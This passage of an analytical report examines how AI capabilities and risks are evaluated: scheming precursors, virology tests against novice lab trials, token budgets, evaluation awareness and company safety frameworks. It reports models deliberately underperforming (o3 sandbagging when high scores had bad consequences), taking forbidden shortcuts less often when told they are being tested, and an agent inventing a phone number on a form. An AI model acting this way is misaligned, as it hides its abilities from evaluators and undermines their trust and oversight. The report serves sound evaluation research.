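A low score on the hard version can hide a model's skill at reasoning about itself. Suppose a model reasons about itself well enough to solve the email task in 80% of attempts when it notices the filter, but it notices the filter only 5% of the time. It will pass the hard version in 4% of attempts. Yet it could well pass a scheming test that needs the same reasoning but doesn't depend on a lucky observation. The hints in the easy version remove the need to notice the filter unaided, which may be why the easy versions predicted better.

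Apollo Research also points out that its scheming tests measured propensity as well as capability. A model that could scheme but didn't would score low, making a correct precursor look like a false alarm. Propensity cannot explain the misses, however, because a model that schemes successfully must be capable of scheming. The misses mean that the precursors were too hard or tested skills that scheming did not require.

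The researchers describe the study as a small piece of evidence, less rigorous than a published paper, and say that both sets of tests could be much better. All 22 models took both sets, so the comparison shows which scores were correlated, not how many months of warning a precursor would have given.

They advise trying to build a test of the dangerous capability itself before settling for a precursor. That is not always possible, and a direct test gives little warning if every current model scores zero. One compromise is to make the real task easier with hints, as in hinted scaling laws, instead of substituting a different task. An evaluator would still have to check that success with hints comes before success without them.

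### Written virology tests

In biology, the early-warning tests are sets of exam questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists averaged only 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

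In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. The test cost an estimated $400,000, according to METR, compared with $1.9 million for the trial in which novices did laboratory work. Evaluators can also repeat it quickly for each new model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That was too little time for an eight-week laboratory trial.

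METR notes that companies used to cite below-expert scores as part of the evidence that a model was safe. This was a reasonable use of a written test, since a model that cannot answer laboratory questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work. But a high score doesn't establish that the model can guide a beginner, because the beginner still has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the instructions by hand.

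### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of that chain, in which people use AI to answer questions and complete tasks on a computer. They recruited 57 novices and compared those who had access to several AI models with those who had only the internet. The tasks came from eight sets of biology tests, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

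On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. Across all the tests, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5.

AI helped novices, but didn't bring them up to the level of the models themselves. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. On a long virology design task, AI access made no clear difference (53.4% with AI and 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone received the key scientific paper and didn't need to search for it. Part of that task's instructions was also missing by mistake.

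The virology result comes from only ten of the 57 participants, each of whom answered many written questions. These ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 worked on the coding and design tasks.

In other studies, people write plans for producing a biological weapon and experts grade the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists several. Two trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, found no significant benefit from AI. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the measured benefit was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say this kind of result contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Opus 4, but criticise earlier trials for having as few as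 eight to ten participants.

### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested the remaining steps. The 77 novices in the AI group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 novices could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

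The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering participants or considerably helping them.

There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). The difference was larger and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned only after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval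 0.74 to 2.62).

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show handling techniques that are hard to explain in words.

The roughly fivefold difference between the 4.16 from the computer study and the 0.79 from the laboratory does not measure how much written tests overstate practical help, because one figure is a ratio of odds and the other a ratio of success rates. The studies also measure different activities, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing such estimates directly for that reason. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from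 failures.

### What forecasters expected

What people expected from the trial is better evidence of whether the written scores misled them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts for completing the three core tasks.

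| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. But much of the error came from underestimating how hard the work is for any novice, with or without AI. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which the trial does not rule out, since its interval for that ratio extends to 2.62. The trial shows that few novices could do the work in eight weeks with the AI models of mid-2025, but it gives much weaker evidence about how much those models improved their chances.

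### Too few successes

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the internet group's success rate, the trial would have needed just over 300 people per group, about four times as many as took part.

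A bigger trial is one solution, but measuring how far each participant gets through the steps also helps, because every participant then provides some information. The researchers used this measure to find that AI probably helped people get further even when they did not finish. But an attacker who completes most of a procedure and then fails may be no more dangerous than one who never started.

### Bad advice from older models

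*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks and found a cause other than a lack of hands-on skill. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose a suitable method, and the right materials from a supplied list, before they began the physical work. An AI model could in principle solve this problem completely. Many people had interpreted the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot provide.

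Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, according to their notebooks. That left 29 who could have succeeded in the physical work, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, even though many had requested several materials, including wrong ones.

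If the other 31 had also chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may have been more careful or skilful in other ways. It also covers only one of the three core tasks and only the AI group, so we can't use it to work out how much better that group would have done than people with only the internet.

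Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit. The reported improvements are evidence of better advice, but a new trial would have to show whether novices can act on it. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. Their median forecast was 7% for an AI group using 2026 models and 11% for a repeat in 2030.

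The models in the trial scored well on virology questions, but experts wrote those questions in precise technical language. A novice may describe a problem vaguely or leave out an essential detail, and a score on expert questions does not measure how good a model's advice would be in that case. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use would probably not have closed the gap.

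### A small trial of newer models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes both written-test scores and a human trial for the same model. Beam, whose weights anyone can download, scored 52% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1% for experts and 50.5% for Kimi K3, another downloadable model.

In the trial, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model they were assigned. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

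Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot establish this, because it had no internet-only group to show how novices would have scored without AI. With ten people per group, it could also easily miss a benefit that only some users get. If one in ten novices could produce a much better plan with a model's help, a group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time. The participant who scored 56 may matter more than the 17 who scored zero, because the danger needs only one capable attacker.

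The written scores were almost equal and did not predict that one group would do better, although one person accounted for most of the difference between the groups. Refusals may also have contributed. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. A trial with ordinary safeguards measures a model's refusals as well as its abilities, so a downloadable model that scores low might score higher if someone removes its safeguards.

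These results suggest that a model's high score on written tests does not reliably predict how much practical help it gives novices. They do not show that the models of late 2026 are safe, because the large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and the trial of newer models was small and tested only planning. Neither trial tested whether AI helps trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and could recognise bad advice.

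### Missing a danger and warning too early

The hard scheming precursors and the written virology tests failed in opposite ways. An evaluator who relied on the precursors could have skipped a scheming test on a model that would have failed it. If the virology scores were read as a warning that AI could already guide novices through laboratory work, that warning came before any trial could demonstrate such an effect.

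For severe dangers, missing a warning is usually far worse than running an unnecessary trial. But if a developer responds to a false alarm by restricting its model, legitimate biologists also lose some of the model's help.

False warnings are also easier to discover than misses. An evaluator who follows each warning with a full test will learn which warnings were false. The evaluator skips the full test when a precursor gives no warning, so a miss can remain unknown until someone causes harm. Apollo Research found the cases its precursors missed only because it tested all 22 models for scheming regardless of their precursor scores.

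An early warning can still be useful if it gives a developer time to prepare. METR estimates that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so it considers when to start developing safeguards separately from when they must work reliably. A high score on a written test could be enough reason to start, even if it is weak evidence that novices can already do harm.

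However, a warning that applies to every model cannot help an evaluator choose between them. Reflection AI gave 13 downloadable models a test about human pathogens on which a score of 31% exceeds that of the median expert. All 13 models passed that mark, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. An evaluator who ran a laboratory trial on every model that beat the median expert would therefore have to run one on all 13.

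Raising the threshold would restore some of the test's value, but nobody knows how high it should be. To find out, researchers would need laboratory trials of models with a range of scores on the written test. The 2025 trial provides only one data point, because participants in the AI group could switch freely between models from three companies. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the written tests that evaluators give each model in between.

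That plan leaves some risk between trials and depends on the developer being able to tighten the safeguards if a later result is alarming. A developer can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model such as Beam once people have downloaded it. For such a model, a trial that finishes six months after release comes too late to change the release decision.

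## Cheap tests that understate a model

Some models scored low on Apollo Research's hard precursors because success depended on one lucky insight. Stopping a test too early can also lower scores. Evaluators cap the number of tokens an agent may use to control the cost, so a failed run may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. This error only lowers scores, so averaging over more tasks does not remove it. A predictor fitted to capped scores will learn to predict those scores, which may be lower than what the agent would achieve with more tokens.

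### What larger token budgets revealed

In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI raised the token caps and recorded how many more tasks the agents solved. In its suite of short hacking challenges, about 8% of tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. A longer exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

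*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, also covers five public benchmarks. The researchers tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, with ten attempts at each task. The agents could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room for it, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the program showed them whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the highest level in common use to the study's cap.

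| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

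The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. The software gains are small compared with the improvement of about 25% in AISI's own summary because that figure compares 1 million tokens with 10 million, and some published software tests already allow more than 7 million. A quick screen at 1 million tokens therefore understates a model's software ability much more than those published tests do. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped at any stage. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running a program.

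McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, so a larger budget helps someone less if they can't tell which answer is right. A hacker usually can tell, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

### Longer tasks and faster progress

AISI also estimated each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the strongest current models, the same increase in tokens raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

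The horizon rises because longer tasks need more tokens, as Bova also estimated. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens used in a successful run. A task that takes a person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied widely. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

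The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. The gap in measured horizons also affects forecasts. AISI had earlier estimated from tests with the smaller budget that horizons double every 4.7 months. At that pace, a two-hour horizon takes 13 months to reach 14 hours, so a forecaster who used only tests with the smaller budget would expect models to reach today's abilities more than a year from now.

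### How a low-budget screen can rank models wrongly

Tests with small budgets used to understate models less. AISI reports that many older models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks. In hacking tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models since November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

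McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models on individual tasks from six benchmarks, including AISI's hacking challenges. The newer models solved more tasks on all six, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on four. On the hacking challenges, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the additional tasks they solved were mostly hard ones, which a small budget is most likely to cut off.

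AISI's results show the gap between older and newer models widening as the budget grows. They do not show models changing places, but an invented example shows how that could happen:

| | Success with 2.5 million tokens | Success with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 46% |
| Newer model | 36% | 68% |

An evaluator who could run only one full test would choose the older model. A correction learned from older models would not help. If those models typically gained six points from the larger budget, the evaluator would predict 42% for the newer model, 26 points too low. The example assumes that the newer model is slightly worse at short tasks, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*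 similarly finds that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gain more on easy ones. It also finds that performance eventually levels off, so an evaluator does not need an unlimited budget.

Many short attempts can't always replace one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that this substitution worked worst on tasks where the agent builds on its earlier work in the same environment, as in software. Stopping once the score is precise, as AISI's optstop tool does, doesn't help either if the cap is too low for the hard tasks.

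Evaluators can at least check whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million, so those scores are lower bounds. AISI is trying to set a minimum budget for each test by finding the point where more tokens no longer help models solve new tasks. It is also trying to forecast high-budget scores from runs that use fewer tokens.

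A test can also be too easy to find a model's limit. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a small set of 38 hard software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what it could not do. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities from the results. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

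### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., May 2026) argues for testing agents on a few long, unscripted tasks in real settings. An ordinary benchmark needs hundreds of tasks to measure average performance, so the budget for each is small. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do at its best can instead spend heavily on one task and study the full record of the work. If a CAPTCHA or another obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent, people may step in, whereas on a benchmark the agent would fail.

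Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass/fail score would have missed.

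The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Preparing the test took another $50 and eight hours of human work. Other open-world evaluations have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear link between cost and difficulty. An Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost $2 million, slightly more than the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

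Kapoor and colleagues describe the aim of these tests as finding the upper bound of an agent's ability, meaning its best performance under favourable conditions. In Barnett and Thiergart's stricter sense, a success establishes only a lower bound, and a single failure is little evidence of what the agent can or can't do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more between runs than between agents, and that the tests cannot cleanly rank models. The tests also need experts to judge the work. Alongside a predictor, they are best used to look for abilities the predictor ruled out, since one success would prove it wrong.

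### When models recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises it is being tested. Developers usually measure this recognition by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about testing. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

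A model can remark on being tested less often even as it gets better at identifying tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, while unprompted remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who relied on the remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by almost four fifths. However, a model that identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it while doing the task.

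Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a certain symbol to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activations, and none worked reliably. The model marked 99.7% of its answers on the exam benchmark MMLU, but only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 14.8% in ordinary conversations. Anyone building a predictor therefore can't assume that a model will classify every safety test as a test, or every ordinary conversation as real.

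The effect on behaviour can also differ between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which two Claude models were given a task on which they sometimes took forbidden shortcuts. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the shortcut rate from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. If an evaluator saw only the 7% and corrected it by the ratio measured on Fable 5.1, they would predict a rate of 7.5% without the line, less than a quarter of the actual 34%.

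Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. Tests of propensities can therefore err in either direction, so an evaluator cannot correct them by adding a standard safety margin.

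Developers do not always publish how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators linked this awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

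Deliberate underperformance affects capability scores more directly. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a question-and-answer test in which its 2025 model o3 learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as losing some of its abilities. The model underperformed in 1.7% of samples near the end of its capability training and in 10.8% by the time of release, after safety training. If a model deliberately failed a random 10.8% of its attempts, a true score of 60% would be measured as about 54%. An error of that size could fall within BenchPress's 90% intervals and go unnoticed. If the failures were concentrated in one dangerous subject, the score for that subject could be far too low while the overall score barely changed.

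These results cast much more doubt on failed tests than on passed ones. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent it was being tested, because completing the task would demonstrate the ability whether or not the agent knew. A low score does not show that a model lacks the ability if the model may have held back, and evaluators skip further tests on the basis of low scores.

### A predictor trained on its own choices

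Evaluators could correct many of these errors if they kept testing cases that might contradict the predictor. But if they run the costly evaluation only on the cases the predictor flags, and then retrain the predictor on the results, they create a feedback loop, because they never collect evidence that it is wrong about the cases it doesn't flag.

If a model's true failure rate is 3% in each of 20 areas of risk, and a predictor guesses 5% for ten areas and 1% for the other ten, the predictor's average is right. The evaluator then tests only the areas with predicted rates above 2%. Retraining the predictor on the results corrects the ten high guesses to 3%, but the ten low guesses stay at 1% because nobody tested those areas. The average prediction falls to 2%, so retraining has made the overall estimate worse.

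An evaluator who compared the retrained predictor with the test results would find no error, because all the results come from the ten areas where it is now right. Further rounds would add results from those same areas and make the predictor look better supported. OpenAI describes its LASER system as combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to find useful data for safety evaluations. LASER could develop this problem if its classifiers were trained only on data they had selected.

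Sampling from real use can provide evidence from outside the loop. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, warns that conventional tests may not reveal new kinds of misbehaviour in a new model. Its method simulates the new model's deployment using real conversations with a recently deployed model, with identifying details removed. This covers situations that no test designer thought of. But like forecasts based on past queries, it leaves out whatever people will try only with the new model.

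### Random audits

A more direct remedy is to run the costly evaluation on a random sample of the cases that the predictor did not flag. Like the minimum sampling rate in importance sampling, this gives every case some chance of being tested. It also measures how often the predictor misses something.

If *n* random audits of unflagged cases all find nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of the unflagged cases are dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to random testing of the simulated agents, where about 3/ε trials without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below ε.

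With the $200,000 evaluation from the earlier examples, the costs would be:

| Audits, all finding nothing | Highest plausible miss rate | Cost at $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $6 million |
| 100 | 3% | $20 million |
| 300 | 1% | $60 million |

Thirty audits that find no danger are weak evidence that the unflagged cases are safe. If 2% of those cases were dangerous, 30 audits would find nothing 55% of the time. If one of the 30 found a danger, the highest plausible miss rate would rise to about 15%, and that case could be used to train the predictor in an area it had missed.

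Random audits become impractical for very severe dangers. It would take about 15,000 clean audits to show that the chance of danger is below 0.02%, the limit given earlier for a miss that costs $1 billion. An evaluator choosing among whole evaluations will not have that many cases. The screen in the first example left about 76 pairs of model and risk area unflagged. Thirty clean audits of those pairs would rule out six or more dangerous ones but not five, and would cost more than testing all the flagged pairs. Random audits are much more practical for single prompts or short agent tasks, where an evaluator may be able to afford a few hundred extra tests.

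The bound applies only to the set of cases the evaluator sampled from, so 300 clean audits of last year's models do not bound the miss rate for a new one. The bound also does not hold for each area separately. If the 300 audits are spread evenly over 30 areas, each area gets ten, and a miss rate of up to 26% remains plausible in any one of them. The evaluator also has to choose the cases at random. An expert who picks suspicious unflagged cases may find more failures, but finding none would not justify the 3/*n* bound.

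Audits cannot detect failures that the costly evaluation would miss. If that evaluation catches only half of the dangerous cases, 300 clean audits are consistent with a miss rate of up to 2% instead of 1%. No number of audits will reveal a danger that appears only with 50 million tokens if every audit stops at 10 million, or an ability that the model hides whenever it recognises a test.

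## Cheap measurements as triggers in company frameworks and regulation

AI companies already use cheap measurements to decide which costly tests to run, and describe how in their safety frameworks. A trigger is a measured value that obliges a developer to test further or add safeguards. It could be exact, such as a benchmark score or an amount of training compute, but most triggers in these frameworks depend on the judgement of company staff.

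The newest version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, from April. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework, but OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version in September. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

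| | What the developer measures | What leads to more testing | Safety margin | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | General benchmarks, model size and origin, sometimes short danger tests | An increase in ability that could undermine the case for safety | Alerts set slightly below the dangerous level | An unnamed "governance function" |
| OpenAI | Automated tests of dangerous skills | A score set in advance, or doubts among internal advisers | No fixed size | Company leadership; the board can reverse its decision |
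| Anthropic | Capabilities, behaviour and the pace of AI progress | A "significantly more capable" model, or three to six months since the last report | No fixed size since 2024 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| EU Code | Light automated tests at points the developer chooses | Test results, monitoring or incidents; a release needs a full assessment | Required, but the developer sets the size | The developer, subject to EU enforcement |

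### Google's screen for updated models

Google fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it. For later versions, it starts with a cheaper check after each round of post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Staff look at the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores. They order another full assessment only if the version is materially better and they believe the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. They may also run shortened danger tests to confirm that the version remains below the dangerous levels.

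Google counts two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new base model therefore gets the full tests, while a version improved by post-training may get only the screen. This is risky because post-training can improve a model's abilities a lot. It produced much of the improvement in the first reasoning models of early 2025, and comparisons based on older models underestimated that improvement.

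Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. One such level is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The alert is meant to go off early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

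When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level. If they judge that it is still far from that level and that its risks are acceptable, they may update the alert threshold. This makes sense if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also allows the company, which would have to pay for further tests, to postpone the next alert. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

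The framework requires no further safeguards for a model that Google judges to be below every level, so a model wrongly cleared at this stage could be released without them.

### From a screening result to a full investigation: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI adopted automated tests because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It still has experts carry out "deep dives", which can include red-teaming and laboratory studies. Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a deep dive, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model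 can do.

The model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that several days of internal tests had found large advances in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

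OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. It covers the capability assessment, alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, and a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated use inside the company.

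OpenAI was right to investigate when it could not rule out the danger, instead of waiting for proof. But the early tests measured hacking directly, which is easier than predicting the result of a laboratory trial from written questions. We also cannot learn from this case how often the automated tests miss a danger. That would require auditing models that score below the indicative thresholds.

Raising an alarm also costs the company money. Astra needed stronger safeguards before release, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. A company that both interprets the screen and pays for the safeguards has a financial reason to read an unclear result as reassuring, although OpenAI did not do so in this case.

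### Why Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to test again whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after three months. The tests also had to give warning before effective compute came within a factor of six of a dangerous level. Since the company would test again after every fourfold increase, this buffer would leave some room for error.

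In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its methods could not confidently predict the buffer, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it. The company had used "rough predictions" instead. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. The revised policy dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for better tests.

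Anthropic's current policy has no numerical capability trigger for testing. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case for proceeding rests largely on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

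A fixed buffer would also run out sooner as progress accelerated. Anthropic illustrates what it means by progress with a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If progress doubles, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, the same buffer lasts less than five months and could run out between two Risk Reports.

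Anthropic avoids part of the problem for biological weapons because its policy commits it to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against misuse by people with basic technical training. A costly test of whether a new model could help such people is therefore less likely to change what Anthropic does, so skipping it is less risky. The test would still matter if it revealed a danger that the existing safeguards could not contain.

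### A threshold that depends on the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to measure than hacking skill. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, or expects them to, and automation is a plausible cause. The earlier rate is the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. A change in pace is a late signal because someone has to observe several models to detect it.

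By February 2026, Anthropic already found it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version, but described such judgements as more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Comparing capabilities was easier than judging whether a model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic accepted that some of the reports would be unnecessary.

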